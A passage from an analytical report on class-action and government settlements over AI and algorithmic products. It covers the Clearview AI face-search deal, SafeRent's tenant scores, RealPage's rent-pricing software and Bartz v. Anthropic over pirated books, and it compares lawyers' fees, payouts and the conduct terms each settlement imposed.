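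| Illinois | 30,000 | $643 | $595 |
| California, New York and Virginia | 30,000 | $322 | $297 |
| Everywhere else | 40,000 | $64 | $119 |

Halving the ratios would cut an Illinois claimant's payment by about 8 per cent and nearly double an Ohio claimant's. An independent lawyer for the national group would have had good reason to ask for that.

Coleman had concluded that the shares reflected the strength of each state's claims. Hamilton thought she might well be right about the order, with Illinois first and the national group last. But neither the order nor the mediator's statement explained the number ten. Hamilton cited a 2011 case over freelance writers' copyrights, in which another appeals court rejected a settlement for the same reason. He did not call the Clearview ratios unfair, and he noted that equal shares would have been unfair to Illinois residents. The national group needs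 its own representative and lawyer, but it does not need separate ones for every state.

He also told Coleman that if the parties propose another deal, she must examine why counsel replaced the eight representatives. She has to decide whether the representatives protected the class, "as opposed to the attorneys' interest in settling this litigation".

This remedy protects class members from one another. The most common complaint from the individual objectors and the attorneys general was that Clearview could carry on as before, and they lost on that point. A new settlement could satisfy the ruling by changing the number of shares, without changing Clearview's searches.

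### What could happen next

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a new settlement. Public Citizen represents the two objectors, and its page on the case, *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, ended with the July ruling. The parties are free to start again, because Hamilton said that a future deal need not resemble this one. They can't simply add a representative to the old text, because its cash option ran from the approval that the court has now vacated and expires in September 2027. Clearview's lawyer told the court that the company had been setting money aside since that approval.

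The Illinois terms of the ACLU settlement expire in May 2027, which may change the bargaining. Clearview could then offer searches to Illinois police again, so extending those terms would no longer duplicate an existing promise. Whether the class could insist on an extension depends on how courts read the exemption for government work.

A separate California suit, *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, might finally produce a ruling on the practice itself. While the appeal was pending, Biometric Update reported that the suit could go before a jury in March 2027.

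### Profit from the searches, or nothing

Schaack described equity settlements as "transforming victims into shareholders". Wainer likewise noted in *Take It at Face Value* that Clearview's success depends on the harms people sued over. One class member told Coleman that she did not care if the company went bankrupt, because she wanted "the bad behavior to be stopped".

Class counsel respond, in Loevy + Loevy's *Judge OKs Loevy’s Innovative $51.75 Million Settlement in Clearview AI Class Action*, that Clearview had few assets with which to compensate anyone. The mediator, retired federal judge Wayne Andersen, agreed after seeing its finances and doubted that it had enough money to reach the end of a trial. Some lenders held a security interest in Clearview's technology, so they would be paid before the class. At the appeal hearing in January 2026, the judges pressed the objectors' lawyer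 to name a fairer alternative, according to Bott (2026) in *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal*.

The reply is convincing about the money. A class that won $500 million from Clearview would probably have collected almost nothing. Bankruptcy might not have stopped the searches either, because the lenders could have taken the technology and sold it.

The argument is less convincing on Clearview's conduct. Clearview would not have agreed to delete its database. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was fighting a British deletion order that it said could end its business. But a nationwide opt-out form would have cost far less, and Clearview already ran one for Illinois and had extended it to other states when their laws required it. Counsel's fee was a percentage of the settlement fund,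 which a form would not have increased, so they had little financial reason to trade any of the stake for one.

The stake would also have given counsel a financial interest in Clearview's success. Their 39.1 per cent of the class's 23 per cent comes to about 9 per cent of Clearview's value, or about $20 million. Until the payout, any new privacy law that shrank Clearview's market would have cost them money. Ordinary claimants would have had the same conflict, but over a few hundred dollars each.

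A settlement paid in equity does punish the owners more than a small cash payment would. Giving up 23 per cent of a company is a large loss for its founders, and it should make investors in the next face-search start-up hesitate. But those investors also learn that a company can keep the database if it shares the proceeds. One of Clearview's founders predicted in 2024 that yearly revenue could reach $1 billion or $2 billion within a decade. Class members would have been paid most if he was right, and by then the company would be selling far more searches of their faces.

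### Who controlled each suit, and what it changed

| | Non-profits' suit | Class action |
|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse a deal | The six organisations | Lead counsel and Clearview, then the judge |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers' pay | $250,000 in four instalments | About $20.2m at the 2024 valuation |
| Who gave up claims | The six organisations | Nearly everyone in the database |
| Money for people in the database | None | A few hundred dollars on average for those who claimed |
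| Changes to the product | Ban on most private access, limits in Illinois, opt-out form | None |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Approval vacated |

Unlike the eight class representatives, the non-profits could say no to their lawyers. They also had a different goal, because a court order helped their clients more than a payment would have. But their control served the public imperfectly, since nobody elected them, people outside Illinois had no say, and the ACLU had its own reasons to announce a "big win" while federal agencies kept their access. Still, their settlement released only their own claims, so anyone else who was dissatisfied with it could still sue.

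The class settlement received far more scrutiny than the other settlement, including public notice, a hearing and an appeal, but would have changed the product less. This was partly because of counsel's incentives and partly because Illinois had given its residents a legal claim that Clearview feared, while most states had not. When California and Virginia passed their own privacy laws, Clearview extended its opt-out programme to their residents without a settlement.

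## Rental algorithms: SafeRent's tenant scores and RealPage's price recommendations

The lawyers for the Clearview class had little financial reason to ask for limits on face searches. Lawyers who sued over two kinds of rental software had different financial incentives and reached different settlements. SafeRent Solutions, which scores rental applicants, settled a small class action run partly by non-profit lawyers. The settlement required it to stop giving landlords scores for applicants with housing vouchers. In the dispute over RealPage's software, which recommends what rent to charge, private lawyers obtained almost $360 million for tenants. The Justice Department secured the main changes to the software and collected nothing from RealPage.

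### How a score could count against voucher holders

A housing voucher is a public subsidy that covers part of a low-income tenant's rent. The housing authority pays this part directly to the landlord, and it averages more than 73 per cent of the rent, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a case page by Cohen Milstein, a private law firm that helped represent the plaintiffs. A typical voucher holder would owe about $540 a month on a $2,000 flat.

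SafeRent gives landlords a three-digit score for each applicant. The landlord picks a cut-off, and SafeRent's report recommends approving the application, approving it with conditions or declining it. Landlords cannot change how the model weighs an applicant's data.

The plaintiffs said that the formula relied heavily on debts unrelated to renting and ignored housing vouchers. An applicant who would owe $540 a month, with the government paying the rest of the rent, could therefore get a low score because of old debts. Cohen Milstein cites an Urban Institute study that found median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers in October 2021. A single cut-off would reject a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants, even though the formula never uses race. Fortune (2024) reported that the lead plaintiff, Mary Louis, a Black woman, learned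 by email in 2021 that a "third-party service" had denied her a flat in Massachusetts.

The suit relied on disparate impact, a legal theory that lets people challenge a neutral practice that falls much harder on a protected group. A defendant can answer that the practice serves a real business need. The plaintiffs said SafeRent had no such need because vouchers already protect landlords' income. SafeRent argued that the federal Fair Housing Act does not cover companies that only screen tenants. The Justice Department and the federal housing department filed a statement supporting the plaintiffs on that point. In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the housing claims proceed and dismissed a consumer protection claim.

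Later plaintiffs can cite the judge's ruling in the SafeRent case against other screening companies, whereas most settlements give them nothing to cite. But she decided only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to proceed. The two sides settled before exchanging much evidence, so no court examined how well the score predicts whether voucher holders pay their rent.

### What SafeRent agreed to

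The conduct terms last five years and had to start within a year of signing, so they expire in 2030 at the latest. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) requires the following:

- SafeRent may not include a score, or an accept-or-decline recommendation based on one, in reports from its "affordable" model, which many landlords use for voucher holders.
- Landlords who use its other two models must certify that the applicant has no voucher. Otherwise they get a report without a score.
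- SafeRent may bring in a replacement score for voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organisation that both sides accept, has found it valid for them.
- SafeRent must explain the changes to landlords.

Before the settlement, applicants had to show that the score was unfair to them. The validation clause shifts the burden of proof to SafeRent, which for five years must satisfy an outside body before it can sell a new score for the same people. The clause sets no minimum accuracy or maximum racial gap, so its strength depends on who does the checking.

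The ban also has gaps. SafeRent can still send landlords the underlying information about an applicant, as well as a credit score from another company, such as FICO, if it names the source. The plaintiffs blamed credit history for much of the problem, yet a landlord could still reject the same person over the same debts without breaching the settlement. SafeRent also does not have to check whether landlords certify truthfully. The main gain is that landlords no longer receive an automatic "decline" and have to make the decision themselves. Some voucher holders may lose out, because a good score would have helped them.

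It is also unclear whether the terms apply outside Massachusetts. The conduct clauses have no geographic limit, but class counsel described them as protecting voucher holders in that state, where all the class members had applied for housing.

### A small fund and a large fee

SafeRent paid $1,175,000 into a fund for the class, which it estimated at 3,300 to 4,200 people. If all of them had filed claims, the average payment after costs would have been roughly $240 to $320. In the agreement's example of 800 claimants, each would receive $1,000 or $1,500. SafeRent had no record of who held a voucher, so the administrator had to notify more than 18,000 people with low scores and then check claims with housing agencies. Claimants could take their money in two parts over two years so that they would not lose public benefits because of a lump sum, a protection that lawyers who work with poor tenants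 would think to include.

Kelley appointed three organisations as class counsel: Cohen Milstein Sellers & Toll, a private firm with a large civil rights practice; Greater Boston Legal Services, a non-profit that regularly represents low-income renters with vouchers; and the National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit that works on behalf of low-income people. Her *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Attorneys’ Fees and Costs* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) awarded them $1,077,547.68 in fees and $22,452.32 in costs, which together equal the settlement's $1.1 million limit. SafeRent paid this in addition to the fund.

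The fee came to 47 per cent of everything SafeRent paid under the class settlement and was separate from the class's money, so it resembles the deals that Hawkins warned about in the Bluetooth case. But there is less reason to be suspicious of it, because any part of the $1.1 million that Kelley refused to award would have gone to the class, whereas a kicker would have returned it to the company. According to Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024), the two sides also agreed in principle on the conduct terms first, then on the money, and discussed the fee only after they had largely settled both. That order makes it harder to trade a weaker deal for a larger fee, although both sides knew that a fee request was coming.

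Kelley also set the fee by the lodestar, so she did not have to assign a dollar value to the conduct terms, which the Incognito lawyers asked their judge to do. Jurimatic's *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al* gives the lodestar as $1,525,744, which would mean the lawyers received about 70 per cent of their normal rates. Jurimatic's summary misstates the size of the fund, but its lodestar is consistent with the lawyers' statement that their time and costs exceeded the limit.

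No class member objected to the settlement, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) took effect unchallenged. The Community Action Agency of Somerville, a local organisation that had also sued, had a separate interest in approval because it had negotiated its own payment, which would become final only if Kelley approved the class deal. The payment did not come out of the class fund, and class counsel took no share of it.

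Enforcement is the weakest part of the settlement. SafeRent certifies to class counsel that it has made the changes, and the court can hear disputes for five years afterward. The conduct clauses do not provide for an outside monitor or a public report. Pignato (2025) recorded no developments as of May 2025 in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, a summary in a database of civil rights cases, and called the settlement "presumably still in force". No public account of compliance had appeared by early December 2026. Class counsel have no financial reason to check compliance, because their fee did not depend on it.

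### How shared data can raise rents together

RealPage's software gives landlords a recommended price every day, according to the Associated Press' *New limits for a rent algorithm* (2025). Prosecutors and tenants describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. Competing landlords send RealPage confidential records, such as the rents in their current leases.
2. RealPage trains a model on the pooled records to estimate what renters will pay.
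3. When a landlord needs a price, the software combines that landlord's details with its rivals' private data and recommends a rent.
4. The landlord accepts the recommendation, in some cases automatically.
5. The new rent joins the pool and influences what the software recommends to the other landlords.

Suppose two neighbouring buildings each have 100 flats renting at $2,000 a month. If only one owner raises the rent to $2,100, ten tenants leave and that owner's income falls from $200,000 to $189,000 a month. If both owners raise the rent, each loses only two tenants and takes in $205,800. An owner who cannot see what the neighbour is doing has good reason not to raise the rent. Software that uses both owners' records to advise them can recommend the increase to each and remove the risk of raising the rent alone.

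Landlords can coordinate rents through a software company without speaking to each other, an arrangement lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the company as the hub. The plaintiffs also alleged that the software had features that limited rent cuts and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing landlords shared sensitive information, according to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on whether they fixed prices. Software that used only one landlord's records and public advertisements might also recommend higher rents, which would normally be legal. The dispute is therefore mainly about the private data and what the landlords did with the recommendations.

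### What the tenants' lawyers won

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A judicial panel sent the cases to one federal judge in Nashville, Waverly Crenshaw. In October 2025, 26 defendants agreed to pay $141.8 million. Rico (2025) reported that Greystar, the country's largest landlord, would pay $50 million of that, and that the smallest payment was $550,000. More than $218 million followed in 2026, including $56 million from Equity Residential and $53 million from Mid-America Apartment Communities.

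On 15 October 2026 Crenshaw gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000. The class includes people who rented a flat between October 2018 and November 2025 in a building licensed to use RealPage's pricing software. They have until 29 January 2027 to claim, so nobody yet knows how much each will receive. Hausfeld, one of the three lead firms, lists RealPage among the defendants in *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* but does not mark which have settled, so it is unclear whether RealPage itself is paying tenants. Strupp described the lawsuit as settled, but Robins Kaplan, another lead firm, says in its own *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* that it continues against the remaining defendants.

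The lawyers' fee will come out of the fund, but no award had been reported by early December. A fee of a quarter of the fund would be about $90 million, more than 80 times what the SafeRent lawyers received.

The tenants' lawyers asked for more than money. According to Freshfields' *Key Development in the Algorithmic Collusion Saga*, the first 26 defendants promised to stop giving RealPage nonpublic data for its recommendations, stop using its software to the extent that it relied on competitors' nonpublic data, change their contracts with RealPage to match, and help the plaintiffs pursue the remaining defendants. Most also agreed not to enforce lease clauses that would have forced tenants into arbitration or barred them from joining a class action. That promise was valuable because such clauses can end a class action before a judge considers its merits.

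These conduct terms limit how landlords use the software and leave its design to RealPage. The company said it did not expect to change its software for customers to keep using it under the settlements. It may already have offered a version that did not use rivals' private data. In that case, the terms might have changed which version landlords used, or they might have changed very little, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Google's promise to keep blocking cookies raised the same problem.

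### What the Justice Department won

The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a proposed consent judgment on 24 November 2025. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains that the judgment sets separate rules for running RealPage's model and for training it.

| Part of the system | Limit on RealPage |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No use of competitors' nonpublic, sensitive data |
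| Training the model | Nonpublic data only if it is at least 12 months old; no data from active leases |
| Geographic detail | No model effects narrower than a whole state |
| Pricing features | Redesign, including no automatic acceptance of rents unless the landlord switches it on |
| Collecting information | No market surveys to gather private data, and no discussion of that data at meetings |
| Oversight | A court-appointed monitor for three years |

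Each limit blocks a different way the software could steer competing landlords to the same rent increase. If it cannot use a rival's current rents, it cannot steer two neighbouring landlords to the same increase today. The training data must be old because a model trained on last week's leases could still carry much of that information in its settings. Without the geographic limit, a model might learn that renters in one neighbourhood will accept a 5 per cent increase and recommend it to all of RealPage's clients there. It could not identify the neighbourhood from an average for the whole of Texas.

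RealPage would also have to help the government's case against landlords who used its software. It would pay no penalty and admit no wrongdoing, as Baker McKenzie (2025) noted, and tenants would get no money. The Tunney Act requires the government to publish the terms of a federal antitrust settlement and invite public comments before a judge decides whether to approve it. No approval had been reported by early December 2026.

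Critics of the RealPage settlement thought its terms were too weak. One told Common Dreams, in *"Terrible for Renters"*, that the settlement "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". The worry is that other companies will assume they may do anything the settlement doesn't restrict. RealPage may still train its software on clients' private records once they are a year old, and rents in most places change slowly enough for those records to be useful. The monitor's term also ends after three years.

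Gail Slater, then head of the department's antitrust division, defended the deal in Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025), calling it "as good as any relief we would get". Its strongest feature is the ban on using rivals' current data, which the process described above mainly relies on. Year-old, statewide data is of little use for matching today's rents in one neighbourhood. The critics have a stronger case on deterrence. A company that keeps everything it earned and promises to stop has lost little, and only the private suits made anyone pay sums on the scale of the alleged harm.

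### How the two RealPage deals fit together

| | Private class settlements | Justice Department's settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Money for tenants | $359.9m, before fees and costs | None |
| Who changes what | Landlords stop sharing private data and using software that relies on rivals' private data | RealPage changes how it trains, runs and sells its model |
| Oversight | No monitor reported | Court-appointed monitor for three years |
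| Suit began | Late 2022 | 2024 |
| First terms | October 2025 | November 2025 |
| Court approval | October 2026 | None reported |

Private lawyers sued well over a year before the government did. The first landlords to settle with them signed almost eight weeks before RealPage's deal with the government, so they can't have copied that deal. They may have borrowed from earlier government deals, since the landlord Cortland had already settled similar claims with the Justice Department. The later private settlements came after the government had announced its terms with RealPage. By then the tenants' lawyers could expect a monitor to police the software and could concentrate on money, although none of them has said this was their plan.

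The private and public settlements also limited what other public officials could win. In June 2026 Crenshaw agreed with the renters and building owners that their settlements covered any damages that attorneys general might seek for residents, according to Law360. The attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for their residents, Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reported. The ruling prevents landlords from paying twice for the same overcharge, which is reasonable. It also means that residents who stayed in the class could collect no more on those claims than class counsel had accepted, even if an elected official thought the amount too low. In October Crenshaw refused to let the attorneys general join further settlement talks but said that he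 would consider their objections.

RealPage then tried to use its federal settlement in a similar way. It argued in a North Carolina court that the settlement made the states' own antitrust claims moot, and the states urged the judge to reject this argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* (September 2026). If RealPage wins that argument, a settlement with no payment would protect it from states that want payment.

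States have collected modest amounts so far. Greystar and the Blackstone subsidiary LivCor each agreed to pay $7 million to nine states, and the District of Columbia settled with two landlords for $9.3 million. Nevada reached the first state settlement with RealPage itself in September 2025. Several cities, including Minneapolis, San Francisco and Philadelphia, instead passed ordinances against using such software to set rents.

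### When private lawyers bargain over a model

The plaintiffs' lawyers in the SafeRent case obtained limits on the model's use, while those in the RealPage class case obtained money and promises from RealPage's customers. The outcomes differed partly because the defendants had different control over the software. SafeRent makes its own scores and could switch them off. Most defendants in the RealPage class case were landlords, who could stop using the software but could not rewrite it.

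Legal fees also favored conduct terms in SafeRent and money in RealPage. A percentage fee was unattractive to the SafeRent lawyers because 25 per cent of the whole $2.275 million package would have been about $569,000, roughly half of what they received. Civil rights law let them claim a lodestar fee instead, which did not shrink when they bargained for conduct terms rather than cash. Federal antitrust law lets private plaintiffs recover three times their losses. With millions of leases at stake, that makes money the natural focus, especially for lawyers paid from the settlement fund.

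The lawyers' goals probably mattered as well. A legal-aid group in Boston will have future clients scored by SafeRent, so it gains from a rule that outlasts the case. The non-profits that sued Clearview also chose limits on the company over money. But Cohen Milstein, a for-profit firm, signed the same SafeRent deal, so non-profit status can't be the whole explanation.

Private lawyers have less need to seek changes to an algorithm when the government is also suing over it. In SafeRent, the federal government filed a supporting statement but did not sue, so if class counsel had not bargained over the scores, probably nobody would have. In RealPage, the Justice Department was already suing over the software and could focus entirely on its design because it was not seeking compensation for tenants.

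The two cases differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. They do suggest that private lawyers find it easiest to obtain limits that are easy to check. A landlord or tenant can check a rule like "no score for voucher holders" by reading a report. A rule that training data must be at least a year old is useless unless someone can inspect the data, which is why the Justice Department asked for a monitor. A class settlement could also require the defendant to pay for a monitor. But the company would probably subtract the cost from its offer to the class, which would also lower the lawyers' fee if it is a percentage of the settlement.

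## Bartz v. Anthropic: a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books, the largest copyright class settlement on record. The authors' lawyers collected far more than the tenants' lawyers did in the RealPage case. But the Justice Department also bargained over RealPage's software, while no government agency was bargaining over Anthropic's conduct. The settlement set no new limits on how the company trains its models.

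### A ruling that separated training from piracy

The original plaintiffs, the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024, according to the *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement* (2026), a joint summary by the two sides. Anthropic had bought printed books in bulk and scanned them, but it had also downloaded files from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, websites that share illegally copied books. The authors' lawyers put the number of pirated copies at about seven million, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors v. Anthropic Copyright Piracy Lawsuit Speeds Ahead* (2025).

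Fair use allows some copying without permission, depending mainly on what the copier does with the work and whether this harms the market for it. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that scanning lawfully bought books and training models on them was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He did not rule on the models' output because the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books.

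Anthropic had won on the question that mattered most to the AI industry, and only the piracy claim was left for trial. But on 17 July Alsup let the three writers represent the other owners of the pirated books, which greatly increased the damages at stake. An owner who registered a copyright in time can seek statutory damages without proving any loss, which for a pirated book might be only the price of one copy. The jury picks the amount from a range set by law. The table applies that range to the 482,460 works that the settlement eventually covered.

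| Award per work | What it represents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for an innocent infringer | $96.5m |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $361.8m |
| $3,109 | The settlement | $1.5bn |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5bn |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4bn |

Alsup had set the trial for 1 December. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to hear an immediate appeal against certification and warned that Alsup's order was the "death knell of the litigation", according to the Daily Journal's *Anthropic reaches settlement in landmark copyright class action*. Companies use that phrase to argue that they will have to settle even if their defence is good. Anthropic put its possible liability at "hundreds of billions of dollars" before the list of works was final. Even $72.4 billion was about 40 per cent of its $183 billion valuation that September.

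The class had its own reasons to settle. If the Ninth Circuit had reversed certification, most authors would have had to sue alone. A judge might also have cut a multibillion-dollar verdict as unconstitutionally large. If the class had a 70 per cent chance of winning a verdict and keeping it, the settlement was worth as much as a trial with an expected jury award of about $4,440 per work if it won. Alsup noted that the most common award in copyright cases is $750, so the class did well unless jurors would have awarded several times that amount, which they might have done given how deliberate the downloading was.

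### What the class received and gave up

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Every claimed work receives an equal share of the fund after costs, and no unclaimed money returns to Anthropic. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that share at $3,127, and Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, reprinted her figures in *Anthropic Settlement Update*.

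By 16 April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent of the list, compared with a median claims rate of 9 per cent in the FTC's study of consumer settlements. People are far more likely to fill in a form for $3,000 than for $7. The administrator also had good addresses, partly because more than 170 publishers and several authors' groups supplied them, and its notices reached potential owners of 99.5 per cent of the works. The claims rate is a share of works rather than people, so a publisher with thousands of titles can raise it a good deal. An author whom the administrator cannot reach, or who never responds, forfeits their part of the payment.

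Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that payments began in the week of 23 November with $2,203.56 per work, about 70 per cent of the total. Anthropic was paying into the fund in instalments that could have run until September 2027. Its stock market listing in November made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

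Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and every copy made from them, except those it is legally required to keep. In return, class members gave up their claims over how Anthropic obtained and copied the listed books before 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over what its models produce and over anything the company did on or after that date, and owners of unlisted books kept all their claims.

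The release covers past training as well as past downloading, so it is still broader than the claim that was going to trial, as Authors Alliance's *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2025) pointed out. Alsup had already ruled against the authors on training, so they gave up only the chance to overturn that ruling on appeal. That chance may have been worth little to a typical class member but was worth a lot to writers as a profession.

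### What the settlement left alone

Anthropic stated in the settlement agreement that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If that is true, destroying the files does not affect Claude. Martínez-Olguín quoted the statement without describing any independent check. The settlement releases claims over past training, so if the statement proved false, class members would probably have to challenge the settlement itself.

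Several objectors wanted more than money, asking for the deletion of AI models, a licensing scheme, credit to sources in Claude's answers, or an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín replied that these requests went beyond the scope of the settlement and the remedies available under it.

A win at trial would probably not have brought these changes either. The jury would have heard only about the piracy, and Alsup had found the training lawful. Deleting a model is also hard to justify as a remedy if the pirated books never went into it. Class counsel could still have asked for a voluntary term, such as a public record of the books Anthropic trains on. They based their fee request on the cash, unlike the Incognito lawyers, who used conduct terms to claim a large fee. Martínez-Olguín treated the destruction of the files as one extra benefit.

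### Alsup's suspicions

Alsup refused to approve the first version of the deal on 8 September 2025. He worried that lawyers would agree terms in private and force them on authors, and that firms with little part in the case would seek a share of the money. He wanted to know how the lawyers would notify the class and how authors and publishers would divide each award, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Gives Preliminary Approval to Anthropic Settlement* (2025). After the lawyers responded, he gave preliminary approval on 25 September. He called the deal "fair", Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025) reported, but said the lawyers would have to be "excellent" to carry it out ethically.

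His suspicion had practical results. He gave detailed instructions for the notice, which told copyright owners that they could opt out and that damages at trial could range from $200 to $150,000 per work. Class counsel promised to collect their fee as class members were paid, rather than as Anthropic paid into the fund. Only the two firms he had appointed, Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein and Susman Godfrey, could collect a fee from the fund. Martínez-Olguín kept to that rule and also refused to reimburse $340,000 that other firms had put towards the costs of the case.

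Alsup was equally wary of lawyers who wanted authors to leave the deal. ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm, advertised for authors who might win up to $150,000 per book. According to an earlier Writer Beware post, the firm failed to make clear that signing up meant opting out of the settlement. At a hearing in November 2025, Alsup warned the firm that promising to sue for authors and then backing out would be "so unethical you should be disbarred", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*.

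### From $300 million to $101.56 million

The agreement let class counsel ask for up to 25 per cent of the fund and let Anthropic contest the request. It had no clear-sailing clause or kicker, two of the warning signs from the Bluetooth case. Counsel first asked for 20 per cent and later 12.5 per cent. The table compares each figure with their final lodestar of $27,082,963.

| Stage | Fee | Share of fund | Multiple of lodestar | Cost per claimed work |
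|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the agreement | $375m | 25% | 13.8 | $851 |
| First request | $300m | 20% | 11.1 | $681 |
| Second request | $187.5m | 12.5% | 6.92 | $426 |
| Award | $101.56m | 6.8% | 3.75 | $231 |

Martínez-Olguín found that even 12.5 per cent would be a windfall, because courts in the region had usually allowed multipliers of 1 to 4. She abandoned the percentage method and multiplied the lodestar by 3.75 to reward a good result in a risky case. The cut from the lawyers' second request left about $195 more for the owners of each claimed work. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* put the award at about $2,953 for each hour the lawyers worked. The judge also reduced the payment to each class representative from $50,000 to $15,000, which is about what the lawyers received for five hours of work.

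The lodestar included 34,381.6 hours, of which the lawyers had worked only 22,490.6 by December 2025. The rest was a forecast of the work needed until February 2027. Martínez-Olguín therefore held back 10 per cent of the fee until the lawyers account for how the money was distributed. If they work less than they forecast, she can reduce the fee by no more than that amount. If they did none of the forecast work, their hours would fall by about a third and their fee by at most a tenth. The holdback still gives them a reason to make sure the payments are completed.

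Counsel argued that their own investigation had enlarged the class, but the judge replied that a percentage fee would still be a windfall. Her reasoning protects this class but gives the next lawyers a weaker incentive to win a large settlement, as Coffee would have predicted. At the usual 25 per cent, a fund of $406 million would have produced the same $101.56 million fee for the same hours. That fund would have paid $842 per work before costs, barely above the legal minimum. Class counsel did not know in August 2025 which method the court would choose, so the weaker incentive cannot have shaped their bargaining much, but lawyers who sue the next AI developer will know about the ruling.

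### Authors, publishers and people outside the list

For most books still under contract, the default split is half to the author and half to the publisher, following a common contract clause. An author whose rights have reverted keeps the full payment. Bloomsbury told investors that 14,087 of its titles were on the list, which would bring it about $21 million. Many writers resented the publishers' share because they saw themselves as the ones harmed by piracy and AI. But a publisher that holds the right to copy a book is also a victim of piracy, and few authors could have shown a judge why their contracts should not apply.

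Authors and publishers had the kind of conflict that caused the Clearview deal to fail. All three class representatives were writers or writers' companies, but the publishers had brought in their own law firms, Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak. In *Judge approves $1.5bn AI copyright settlement*, the International Publishers Association credited those firms with helping to make the deal possible. The settlement also lets co-owners agree on a different split, or ask a court-appointed special master to decide from their contract, instead of holding everyone to a single ratio.

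Textbook authors have no default split with their publishers and must rely on their contracts. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026) reported that their association complained to the judge in October 2026 that some publishers were claiming 85 to 95 per cent of a book's payment. Many authors no longer had their contracts and could not afford a lawyer. The association also described errors in the online portal and a confusing first email that many authors had missed. About three dozen claimants had asked it for help, too few to show how common these problems are. The special master's decisions cannot be appealed, so an author who misses a step may have no other remedy. The November payment excluded disputed works, but their owners can be paid later, according to the official site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

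The list left out most of the pirated files. Its 482,460 works are about 7 per cent of the alleged seven million copies, although duplicates probably explain part of the gap. To be listed, a book needed a standard book number and a US copyright registration made within set time limits. These limits follow the law on statutory damages, and they made the class easier to certify because every owner could rely on the same kind of proof. They also penalised authors whose publishers had neglected to register their books, and foreign publishers with less reason to register in the United States. Several Italian publishers asked to join and were refused.

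Martínez-Olguín held that people outside the class had no standing to object because the settlement left their claims intact. This is legally correct, but without statutory damages an unregistered author might recover only the price of a copy, and no lawyer would take that case. Authors Alliance observed that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class.

The judge also refused most requests to opt out of the settlement after the deadline. She made exceptions for the novelist Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico, reads Spanish, received no notice in Spanish and had suffered a stroke, and for Esquivel's nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells.

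### Appeals and separate suits

Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak appealed the refusal to pay them just before the August deadline, according to Cader's *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing* (2026). Another firm, CDAS, also appealed, and said it was not seeking to change the total fee. An appeal over fees alone does not delay payments to the class, according to *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits.

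These firms have a better case than Alsup's talk of "add-on" lawyers suggests. The Clearview ruling called for separate lawyers when a class is divided, and few lawyers will do that work without pay. But a judge who pays every firm that joins a case encourages more to do so. Paying these firms out of class counsel's award, rather than increasing the total fees, would cost the class nothing.

On 31 August a class member whose objection the judge had rejected also appealed, over the unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fee. The clerk told her to refile the appeal in the proper form, and no outcome has been reported. Her appeal could have delayed the payments for much longer, but they went ahead in November. No ruling on the firms' appeals had been reported by early December either.

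Owners of 1,802 works opted out, in 350 valid requests. One co-owner's request removed the book for all its owners, so an author could take an unwilling publisher out of the deal, and a publisher could do the same to an author. Roughly a third of those who opted out have sued:

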